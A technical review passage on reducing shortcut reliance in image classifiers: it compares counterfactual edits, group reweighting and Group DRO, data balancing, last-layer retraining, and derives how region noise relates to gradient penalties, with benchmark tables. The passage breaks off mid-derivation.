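Counterfactual pairs let a developer enforce invariance to the shortcut directly. Without them, the developer can check only a weaker condition. When the label causes the features, an invariant classifier's outputs must have the same distribution within each class for images with and without the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues turn this condition into a penalty, but note that a classifier can meet it without being invariant, because the condition compares groups rather than individual images. The condition can't be checked for malignant lesions, because none has a patch.

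Developers can't make every possible edit, but more varied edits can still reduce a model's potential reliance on a shortcut. For a simplified model with one core input and one shortcut input, Heo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the output can change when the shortcut changes. The limit is proportional to the largest gap, measured along the shortcut's range, between any possible input and the nearest one on which training reached a low loss. More varied edits narrow these gaps.

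### Edits made by image generators

Image generators can edit shortcuts that are hard to cut out or paste in. Yadav and colleagues use one program to find the object, another to trace its outline, and a diffusion model, FLUX.1-Fill, to paint a new background from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". The new backgrounds need not appear in the training set. According to Yadav and colleagues, *DDB* (2025) instead repaints the object and keeps the background.

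*BiasEdit* (2026) also detects the biased attribute, using a statistical analysis of image descriptions, and then edits the images with text instructions. This improved classifiers even when every training image followed the bias. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) takes its edits from the classifier's own counterfactuals, which a person or another network accepts or discards.

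In medical imaging, some edits are nearly impossible to make by hand. *PRISM* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove medical devices from chest X-rays. The original classifier still predicted a device after its removal, probably because devices often accompany fluid around the lungs. Retraining with the edited images corrected this error.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) edits X-rays so that they appear to have been taken from a different view. The experiments varied how strongly the view predicted fluid around the lungs, and compared these counterfactuals with random upsampling and conventional augmentation, using training sets of equal size. Adding the counterfactuals made predictions less likely to change with the view, without reducing the classifier's ability to detect fluid. But the test for such changes also used generated images,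 so the improvement may partly come from training the classifier on similar images.

A realistic generator is not always necessary. Diffusion models need dozens of steps per image, so Roder and Schweighofer used a faster type of generator to fill the holes in their backgrounds. They found that the quality of the fill often mattered little, and that shuffled pixels or a constant color worked almost as well. These simple fills can't change an X-ray's view, because the view affects the whole image and leaves no region to fill.

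## The case for reweighting groups

Group reweighting needs only a label for the shortcut in each image. This suits shortcuts such as the view of a chest X-ray, which is easy to record but hard to edit. Advocates of reweighting argue that a shortcut does harm through its correlation with the class, so a developer can remove the correlation without editing the images or penalizing the model's explanations.

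### Weights that remove the correlation

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the shortcut label only in training, so the finished classifier does not need it. They give each image with label *y* and shortcut value *v* the weight

*w*(*y*, *v*) = P(*y*) P(*v*) / P(*y*, *v*)

The numerator is how often this pair would occur if label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is how often it actually occurs. Pairs that occur less often than they would if the two were independent therefore get more weight.

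Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images in two equal classes, and a patch appears in 490 images of class A and 10 of class B. Each label and each shortcut value has probability 0.5, so the numerator of every group's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weight is 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51, for the two large groups and 0.25/0.01 = 25 for the two small ones.

Now suppose that the developer instead replaces the patch region in every image with the same region from an image drawn at random from the whole dataset. Half of the drawn images have a patch, whatever the label of the image that receives the region. Both remedies lead to the same joint distribution of label and shortcut, P(*y*)P(*v*):

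| Group | Images | Weight | Total weight | Expected images after random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, patch | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 250 |
| Class A, no patch | 10 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Class B, patch | 10 | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Class B, no patch | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 250 |

The whole images have the same distribution too only if the core feature and the shortcut are independent within each class. Makar and colleagues assume this, and that the core feature can be fully determined from the image. They prove that the best classifier for the weighted distribution then uses only the core feature, and that its expected loss stays the same however the correlation between shortcut and label changes. But if patches tend to accompany clear-cut lesions, as Nauta and colleagues suspected, the patch can still help to predict the label after reweighting, which preserves that link, whereas random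 replacement breaks it.

Reweighting increases variance. About 250 different images of class B have a patch after replacement, but only 10 do after reweighting, and each of those counts as much as 49 images from a large group. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 1,000²/12,755, or about 78. The weighted average loss is roughly as noisy as an average over 78 equally weighted images.

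To reduce this variance, Makar and colleagues penalize the difference between the network's internal representations of images with and without the shortcut. They prove that if the two weighted distributions differ by at most τ, and the representation contains enough information to determine the label, a change in the correlation raises the expected loss by less than 2τ. The penalty still needs the weights because without them, 98 percent of the patched images in the example belong to class A, so making the representations match would also remove information about the class.

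### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Fixed weights correct for the sizes of the groups but not for their difficulty. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore train the network on whichever groups it currently handles badly. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), looks for the network parameters θ that minimize

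max*ₖ* *L*ₖ(θ)

where *L*ₖ is the average loss in group *k*. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so this objective covers every possible mixture.

An earlier algorithm trained on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight *q*ₖ, with the weights summing to 1, and alternate between two updates:

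*q*ₖ ← *q*ₖ exp(η*L*ₖ) / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ exp(η*L*ⱼ)

θ ← θ − α Σₖ *q*ₖ ∇*L*ₖ(θ)

Each iteration first shifts weight toward groups with high loss, then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. With a step size of η = 0.1 for the group weights, a group with a loss of 2 gains about 21 percent in weight per iteration relative to a group with a loss of 0.1. The extra arithmetic adds less than 5 percent to the training time.

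If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show by a counterexample that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In their two image experiments, fixed weights that sampled all groups equally did nearly as well as Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0 percent with equal sampling and 91.4 percent with Group DRO. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy there was 83.3 percent with equal sampling and 88.9 percent with Group DRO. Equal sampling did worse than ordinary training on a text benchmark, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and negation words such as "never" are a shortcut to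 the answer "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy was 64.8 percent with equal sampling, 66.4 percent with ordinary training and 77.7 percent with Group DRO.

### Why memorization cancels the weights

A large network can fit every training image, including the exceptions to the shortcut. All the losses are then close to zero, so multiplying some of them by 25 makes little difference. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, also has little left to reduce. With the usual settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks classified nearly every training image correctly in every group. On CelebA test images, worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent with both ordinary training and Group DRO.

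The linear model with score *uc* + *vs* shows how this happens. Suppose that each training image also has a feature of its own, of size *R*, which the model can use to memorize it. The core feature and the shortcut together contribute *u* + *v* toward the correct answer on images where they agree, and *u* − *v* where they disagree. If every image must score at least 1, memorization has to supply the rest. With *N* images that follow the shortcut and *M* that contradict it, the smallest weights that achieve this minimize

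*u*² + *v*² + (*N*/*R*²)(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*M*/*R*²)(1 − *u* + *v*)²

This expression depends on the number of images in each group but not on their weights in the loss, because every image has to reach a score of 1 whether its weight is 0.51 or 25. For the example's 980 and 20 images, with *R*² = 100, the solution is *u* ≈ 0.62 and *v* ≈ 0.33. The model relies partly on the shortcut and largely memorizes the exceptions. If the developer discards all but 20 of the 980 images, the solution becomes *u* ≈ 0.29 and *v* = 0.

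Real training does tend toward solutions of this kind in simple cases. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier proofs about logistic regression trained by gradient descent. They show that when a linear rule can separate the classes, the direction of the model's weights approaches that of the smallest weights that give every example the required score.

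Sagawa and colleagues restored the effect of Group DRO by strengthening the penalty on large network weights, which made memorization harder. They raised the penalty's coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network could no longer fit every training image, so the training objective determined which groups it misclassified. Under this penalty, a network trained the ordinary way correctly classified only 35.7 percent of the worst group's training images on Waterbirds, compared with 97.5 percent for one trained with Group DRO. On test images, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3 to 84.6 percent on Waterbirds and from 37.8 to 86.7 percent on CelebA.

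These comparisons exaggerate the gain on Waterbirds, because the strong penalty lowered the result of ordinary training from 60.0 to 21.3 percent. Compared with ordinary training at its usual settings, the gain was about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA. Group DRO did about as well with early stopping as with the penalty, reaching 86.0 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA.

Small groups still generalized worse. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*ₖ to each group's loss, where *n*ₖ is the group's size and *C* is a tunable constant, to give small groups even more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and 87.8 percent on CelebA.

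### Balancing by discarding images

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether such an elaborate method was necessary. One of their alternatives cuts every group to the size of the smallest. According to *SAGE* (2026), Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Cutting each group to 56 images leaves 224 of the 4,795.

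Networks trained on these small subsets reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent on Waterbirds and 85.6 percent on CelebA. Group DRO reached 87.1 and 86.9 percent in the same study, and these differences are within the variation between runs. Sampling the groups equally from the full dataset gave 87.6 and 84.3 percent, but its advantage faded with too much training, while discarding images gave stable results. The linear model may explain this, since discarding images changes *N* and reweighting them does not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers on heavy-tailed data.

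Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels mattered more for choosing settings than for training. With a group-labeled validation set and a broad search over settings, even ordinary training reached 85.5 percent on Waterbirds. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text benchmarks, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. A developer who adds group labels only to the validation images may therefore get much of the benefit.

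### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier combines the features that earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that ordinary training learns good core features but gives them too little weight in this layer. To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent, and from 38.4 to 94 percent for a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds.

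Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this result. The developer trains a network normally, discards its last layer, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Kirichenko and colleagues took this dataset from the validation images, repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the weights. A penalty that favors weights of exactly zero helped drop irrelevant features. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune, and the fit takes minutes even for a very large dataset.

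DFR reached 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA. It had an advantage on Waterbirds because it trained on the validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. But Group DRO and the other methods used the same images to choose their settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled images should train on them.

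The method fails if the core feature never reaches the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this when they paired photographs of cars and trucks with simple digits that perfectly predicted the class. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers. Holstege and colleagues improved DFR on Waterbirds by first rescaling the features so that the features with the largest variation no longer had an advantage.

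### Where the benchmarks stand

Reported scores for Group DRO have hardly changed since 2019. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 90.6 percent on Waterbirds and 89.3 percent on CelebA. The paper's method, POTER, does about as well using group labels only for the validation images. It gives more weight to training images that resemble validation images from the rare groups, so weights also vary within a group. For instance, a waterbird in front of both land and water gets more weight than one on open water.

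| Training | Year | Waterbirds: worst group (%) | CelebA: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, strong weight penalty | 2019 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 2019 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Equal groups by discarding images | 2021 | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| DFR | 2022 | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Ordinary training | 2026 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Group DRO | 2026 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| POTER | 2026 | 90.9 | 90.4 |

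Most of these results come from ResNet-50, a network design from 2015. *A²* (2026) reaches 95.3 percent on Waterbirds by combining newer pretrained networks with crops around the regions they attend to. Cropping the center of each image instead gives 94.9 percent with the larger of these networks, because the birds tend to be in the middle. Newer networks do not solve the problem by themselves. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, has a worst-group accuracy of only 57.1 percent.

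Group DRO is also sensitive to mislabeled training images, which clean benchmarks don't test. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels at random, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6 to 72.9 percent, and with 30 percent flipped it fell to 52.2 percent. Mislabeled images have high losses, so a method that gives more weight to high losses increases their influence. Accuracy could fall further if a developer derives the groups from the recorded labels, because flipping 10 percent of them would add about 350 landbirds to the group of 56 waterbirds on land. POTER still reached 85.3 percent with 30 percent of labels flipped, but it requires correctly labeled validation images.

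### Shortcuts without a location, and groups without images

The best argument for reweighting is that it doesn't require locating the shortcut in the image. In CelebA, signs of gender are spread over the face and hair, so a mask that covered them would also cover the hair color that the network has to recognize. Reweighting uses a gender label for each portrait instead. Sagawa and colleagues list other shortcuts that a developer can express as groups, including patient demographics and differences between batches of biological samples. Such labels often come with the data, as a hospital's name or a patient's age does.

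Labels can be used to choose which images a network learns from, but they don't specify which features it should use, and the last layer may not be able to separate those features. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on images with altered textures to make the network rely on shape instead of texture. In images where shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4 percent.

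The main objection is that reweighting needs counterexamples. Makar and colleagues have to assume that every combination of label and shortcut occurs, because otherwise their formula divides by zero, as it would if no training image showed a cancer beside a colored patch. Having a single counterexample is barely better, because that one image gets so much weight. If one of the small groups in the example had one image instead of ten, that image would get a weight of about 250, a quarter of the total. When Roder and Schweighofer removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2 to 27.6 percent.

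DFR relaxes this requirement because only the small set used for the last layer needs to contain the counterexamples, but that set must still include every group. If no such images exist, a developer can create them by editing and then reweight the resulting data, as Yadav and colleagues did with their generated backgrounds. This brings back the work of finding the shortcut in each image and changing it convincingly.

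## When noise in a region equals a gradient penalty

Adding weak noise inside a mask trains almost the same model as an explanation penalty that uses the same mask. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) proved this for noise added to every input. Tikhonov regularization penalizes the derivatives of a fitted function. With one small change, the proof also works for noise inside a mask.

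### What weak noise adds to the loss

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for image *x*, and let the loss be the squared error (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², where *y* is the label written as a number. Training adds a fresh random number *ε*ᵢ to each pixel *i*. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², is uncorrelated between pixels, and has nothing to do with the image or its label. If it is weak, the output is approximately

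*f*(*x* + *ε*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ *ε*ᵢ*ε*ⱼ ∂²*f*/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ

To get the loss, subtract *y*, square the result, and drop everything beyond second order in the noise. Then average over the noise. Terms with a single *ε*ᵢ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Products of noise on two different pixels vanish because the noise is uncorrelated, and each *ε*ᵢ² averages to σ². What remains is

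(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² + σ² (*f*(*x*) − *y*) Σᵢ ∂²*f*/∂*x*ᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on squared gradients. This makes sense, because noise in a pixel causes larger errors if the output changes steeply with that pixel. The third term is a nuisance. It contains second derivatives, which are expensive, and it can be negative without limit, so a training program could lower it forever. (Bishop's printed formula halves this term, a slip that does no harm because the term drops out.)

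Webb had already derived this expression in 1993. Bishop showed that the third term doesn't affect the result of training. The factor *f*(*x*) − *y*, averaged over all the labels a given image could have, is the difference between the output and the average label. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error outputs exactly the average label, so this difference is zero even if individual labels are far from the output. Weak noise moves the best function away from the average label by an amount proportional to σ². The third term also has a factor of σ², so at the new minimum it is of order σ⁴, which the expansion has already neglected.

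The two losses are different functions of the weights, but they have the same minimum to order σ². Bishop also describes a third way to reach that minimum, by training without noise and then correcting the weights once, using the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

### What the proof assumes

The noise has to be small compared with the distance over which the network's gradient changes, because otherwise the neglected terms matter. The network also has to have second derivatives. Bishop works in the limit of a large dataset, where averages over the labels are well defined, and assumes the network is flexible enough to output the average label for every image. Training has to reach the minimum, because the third term disappears only there.

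This equivalence requires the noise to be uncorrelated between pixels. If a program adds the same random number to every pixel in a region, the products *ε*ᵢ*ε*ⱼ for different pixels average to σ² instead of zero, and the penalty becomes σ² (Σᵢ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)². A network could avoid this penalty by responding to contrasts inside the region, because their gradients cancel in the sum, but they would not cancel if each gradient were squared separately.

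### Noise inside a mask

With a mask *m*, region noise adds *m*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ to pixel *i*. The variance of the noise is then σ²*m*ᵢ, and the same steps give the penalty

σ² Σᵢ *m*ᵢ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

This is an input-gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, applied to the plain output and with σ² as its weight.

Under these conditions, region noise and the explicit penalty differ mostly in computation. Each noisy copy gives only a random estimate of the penalty, while the explicit penalty gives the average of these estimates directly but requires a second differentiation.

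### The version for classifiers

For cross-entropy with two classes, let *p* be the predicted probability of one of them. Bishop's argument again removes the terms that contain the difference between output and label, and with a mask it leaves

(σ²/2) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ (∂*p*/∂*x*ᵢ)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In terms of the log-odds *z*, the same penalty is

(σ²/2) *p*(1 − *p*) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ (∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the network is least confident and is close to zero when it is confident. A model can therefore lower this penalty by relying less on the masked pixels or by becoming more confident. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point this out for logistic regression, where the same formula holds with the model's weights in place of the gradients.

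The penalty of Ross and colleagues instead weights confident predictions most, because its factor is (1 − 2*p*)², which equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). Weak region noise and this penalty therefore suppress the same gradients but act most strongly on different images. Weak noise has little effect on the confident predictions that a strong shortcut tends to produce. Stronger noise has more effect than the formula implies, since Wager and colleagues found that the approximation underestimates the true penalty for very confident predictions.

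Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the calculation to deep networks with any number of classes. If *z*ₖ is the network's score for class *k* before conversion to probabilities, noise in the masked pixels adds

(σ²/2) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ [Σₖ *p*ₖ (∂*z*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ)² − (Σₖ *p*ₖ ∂*z*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the classes' derivatives, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A pixel that raises all the scores equally adds nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

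Camuto and colleagues also tested how much this formula leaves out by adding noise to the input and every hidden layer of six-layer networks. In 250 randomly initialized networks, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the penalty was always larger than the neglected remainder, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the explicit penalty had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise. These results support the expansion for ordinary networks, but the noise covered whole images and hidden layers, so the experiments don't show that the match is equally good for noise in a small masked patch.

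### An exact case, and why large regions need so much noise

In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, *f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Its gradient is the same everywhere and its second derivatives are zero, so nothing has to be neglected. The average loss under region noise is exactly

(*f*(*x*) − *y*)² + σ² Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*w*ᵢ²

for noise of any size. This needs neither a large dataset nor a flexible model, and the noise need not follow a normal distribution. When the mask covers every input, the formula is the well-known equivalence between noise and ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared weights.

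Heo and colleagues use a linear model to show a weakness of region noise. Their model has *D* irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to the label, and one core input, which equals the label plus noise of variance 1/*K*, so a larger *K* means a more precise core input. In their proof, they average over region noise with σ = 1 and leave out the loss on clean images. They find a weight of 1/(*D* + *K*) on each irrelevant input and *K*/(*D* + *K*) on the core input.

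The result for any σ takes only a few lines. Let the labels be −1 and 1, equally often. Let *u* be the weight on the core input and *v* the total weight on the shortcut, split equally among its *D* inputs. The average loss is

(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *u*²/*K* + σ²*v*²/*D*

The first term is the error from weights that don't add up to 1, the second comes from the noise in the core input, and the third comes from the region noise. Setting the derivatives with respect to *u* and *v* to zero gives *u*/*K* = σ²*v*/*D*, since both equal 1 − *u* − *v*. The shortcut's share of the total weight is therefore

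*v*/(*u* + *v*) = *D*/(*D* + *K*σ²)

Heo and colleagues' weights add up to exactly 1 and these add up to slightly less, but the share is the same.

Half of a 28 by 28 MNIST image has 392 pixels. With *D* = 392, *K* = 10 and σ = 1, the share is 392/402, or 97.5 percent. The noise on each pixel is as large as the signal, yet the model still relies almost entirely on the shortcut. It can do so because the average of 392 noisy pixels has an error of only 1/√392, or about 0.05, while the core input has an error of 0.32. Reducing the share to 10 percent takes σ² = 9*D*/*K*, so the noise has to grow with the square root of the region's size:

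| Pixels in the region (*D*) | Shortcut's share of the weight at σ = 1 (%) | σ needed for a share of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 (an original decoy square) | 61.5 | 3.8 |
| 392 (half an MNIST image) | 97.5 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 (about a tenth of a 224 by 224 image) | 99.8 | 67.1 |

*These figures are for K = 10.*

A σ near 19 is very large for inputs that are always −1 or 1. If the clean images stay in training and count as much as the noisy ones, as they can in the full Avg-Ex loss, only half of the noise variance is effective and the share at σ = 1 rises to 98.7 percent. If the same random number is added to all 392 pixels, the noise does not average out, and the share is 1/(1 + *K*σ²), or 9.1 percent at σ = 1.

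Heo and colleagues present the result as a drawback of training on perturbed inputs, and as a reason to add a gradient penalty. But a squared-gradient penalty with weight λ = σ² turns the loss into

(1 − *u* − *v*)² + *u*²/*K* + λ*v*²/*D*

which is the same expression, so the penalty leaves the same share of the weight on the shortcut. At λ = 1 this is again 97.5 percent, and a share of 10 percent requires λ of about 353. Each of the 392 shortcut inputs then has a small gradient, and a penalty on squares barely registers many small gradients. In this model, the penalty's only advantage is practical. A developer can raise λ to 353 without showing the network images that consist mostly of noise. The gains that Heo and colleagues found from combining the two methods must have another source, such as the nonlinearity of real networks or the different weighting of confident images.

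### Where the core feature's own noise comes in

The shortcut keeps some weight only because the core input is imperfect. As *K* grows, its share falls toward zero for any σ above zero. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a related linear model in which the core feature causes the label and shares a hidden cause with the shortcut. If the model measures the core feature exactly, regression gives the shortcut no weight, and adding noise to the shortcut changes nothing. If the core feature is noisy, the shortcut gets some weight, and adding noise to the shortcut moves weight back to the core feature. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the noisy case applies to a deep network trained on limited data, because its internal features measure the core feature imperfectly.

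They tested this idea on text by replacing words with random ones. Randomizing the words that people had not marked as relevant made a sentiment classifier trained on 1,700 film reviews about 10 percent less accurate on film reviews, but 1.5 percent more accurate on Yelp reviews. Randomizing the marked words cut accuracy on Yelp reviews by about 29 percent. On a task of classifying how two sentences relate, randomizing the unmarked words lowered accuracy on other datasets too, but by less than on the original one. Noise on irrelevant words therefore shifted the classifiers in the expected direction, but did not always improve their accuracy on other datasets.

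Some nonlinear networks also have an exact result that holds for large noise. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, studied networks with one hidden layer, a linear output and S-shaped hidden units that follow the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging such a network's output over normally distributed noise has the same effect as dividing each hidden unit's weights by √(1 + σ²‖*w*‖²). If noise is added only inside a mask, ‖*w*‖² includes only the weights on masked pixels, but the division still applies to all of the unit's weights. Strong noise in the region therefore flattens the average response of any unit that uses masked pixels, including its response to the core feature. Units with zero weight on those pixels are unchanged, so the network can still respond strongly to the core feature through them.

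### Replacing the region removes the weight entirely

Region replacement has a different effect in the linear example. Suppose that all *D* shortcut inputs come from another randomly chosen example and so equal that example's label. The new values are independent of the original label and of the core input, and the average loss is

(1 − *u*)² + *u*²/*K* + *v*²

Any weight on the shortcut now only adds error, so the best *v* is exactly zero for every *D*. There is no noise level to choose. With *K* = 10, the weight on the core input is 10/11.

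Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, also obtain zero weight on the shortcut, using another kind of edit. They add copies in which the core features and the label change while the shortcut stays the same, so each shortcut value occurs with both labels. Least-squares regression gives a feature no weight if it is uncorrelated with both the label and the other features, and these copies remove both correlations. Joshi and He also show that if the edits leave a core feature unchanged, the model cannot distinguish it from a shortcut and learns to ignore it as well.

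Reaching zero also requires removing the original images from training. If half of the training images keep their own shortcut values and the other half get replacements, the best share in the example is 6.3 percent, still far below the 97.5 percent left by noise with σ = 1.

Additive noise obscures the original signal in a region, whereas replacement removes it entirely. With noise, enough pixels or averaging can still recover the signal.

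### Worst-case changes and absolute gradients

Training on the worst perturbation instead of a random one leads to another gradient penalty. Suppose that an adversary can change each masked pixel by up to κ and wants to raise the loss ℓ as much as possible. To first order, changing pixel *i* by *ε*ᵢ changes the loss by *ε*ᵢ ∂ℓ/∂*x*ᵢ. The adversary's best move is to change every masked pixel by the full κ, in the direction of its gradient, which gives

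max ℓ(*x* + *ε* ⊙ *m*) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + κ Σᵢ *m*ᵢ |∂ℓ/∂*x*ᵢ|

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves this for changes to the whole image and for other ways of limiting the adversary. Its training loss weights the original and perturbed images equally, so the penalty has weight κ/2. Its experiments also compared perturbed training with an explicit gradient penalty, and the results agreed well with the first-order formula. PGD-Ex, which searches for the worst perturbation inside the mask, therefore also acts as an explanation penalty when κ is small.

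This penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas random noise penalizes the gradient of the output. For two classes, the gradient of the loss is, apart from its sign, 1 − *p* times the gradient of the log-odds, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The penalty is therefore weak on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, as is the penalty from weak random noise.

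The change from squares to absolute values matters more for large regions, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, while the adversary's changes all push the output the same way. In the linear example with σ = 1, each of the 392 shortcut inputs has a weight of about 0.0025. The squares of these weights add up to 0.0024, but their absolute values add up to 0.97.

For linear regression, the effect of the worst perturbation is again exact at any size. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst squared error is the square of the absolute error plus κ times the summed absolute weights. With a mask, only the masked weights count:

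(|*y* − *f*(*x*)| + κ Σᵢ *m*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ|)²

Expanding the square gives the ordinary loss, the first-order penalty and a term in κ². In the example, only the κ² term penalizes a model that relies entirely on the shortcut. Such a model fits every label exactly, so the gradient of its loss is zero, and so is the first-order penalty.

For *K* = 10, the model that minimizes this exact loss puts no weight on the shortcut once κ exceeds about 0.38, whether the region has one pixel or 5,000. With random noise, reducing the share to 10 percent takes σ near 19 when the region has 392 pixels. Absolute-value penalties often set weights to exactly zero, as in lasso regression, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro and colleagues found that worst-case training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights on a medical dataset with ten variables.

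Heo and colleagues' warning about large regions therefore applies to average noise, not to worst-case training as such. They attribute the problem to the difficulty of finding the worst perturbation when many pixels can change. The example fits that explanation, because the worst perturbation in a linear model is known exactly and the region's size no longer matters. The search in a deep network may miss the worst perturbation, which weakens the protection.

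### Replacing pixels by their mean at random

Some training programs hide parts of an image by filling them with an average value. It is tempting to treat this as one more kind of noise, but it leads to a different penalty. Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan (2020), in *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation*, analyze linear regression in which each feature is replaced, independently and with probability *q*, by its mean over the dataset. They define a feature's contribution as its weight times its value, *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ. With unlimited augmented data, the fitted model is the one that minimizes the summed squared error on the *n* original examples plus

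−*qn* Σⱼ≠ₖ cov(*w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)

In the proof, the replacement multiplies each feature's variance and its covariance with the label by 1 − *q*, but it multiplies the covariance between two features by (1 − *q*)², because a pair contributes only when neither is replaced. The features therefore look less correlated than they are. As *q* approaches 1, the solution approaches a set of separate regressions, one for each feature.

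This penalty is high when contributions cancel each other. When they reinforce each other, it is negative and so acts as a reward. If the features are uncorrelated, it is zero however large the weights are, while the penalty from additive noise still shrinks them. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar contrast. Additive noise increases the variance of the data by the same amount in every direction, whereas randomly hiding features tends to make the variances in different directions more equal.

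Random mean replacement over the whole image can make a model rely more on a known shortcut. In the earlier linear model, the score is *uc* + *vs*, where the core feature *c* and the shortcut *s* both equal the label and *u* + *v* = 1. The penalty is then −2*qnuv*, which is lowest at *u* = *v* = ½, so it would push a model that uses only the core feature toward using both equally. This is the wrong goal when the developer already knows that one feature is a shortcut, although Liu and colleagues consider such sharing desirable for robustness, and it does help if either feature may be missing.

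Replacing pixels only inside the mask avoids this pressure, but the result depends on whether they are replaced separately or together. In Heo and colleagues' setting, with 392 shortcut pixels, *K* = 10 and *q* = ½, replacing each pixel separately leaves 98.7 percent of the weight on the shortcut, because about half of the shortcut pixels remain visible in every image. Replacing the whole region at once in half of the images leaves 16.7 percent.

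## Where noise, replacement and gradient penalties come apart

Region noise matches a gradient penalty when the changes to the pixels are small. A colored patch is either beside the lesion or absent, so adding or removing it is a large change.

### A patch is present or absent

Let *x* stand for the patch, with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and suppose that a network's output is

*f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(*x* − 0.5)))

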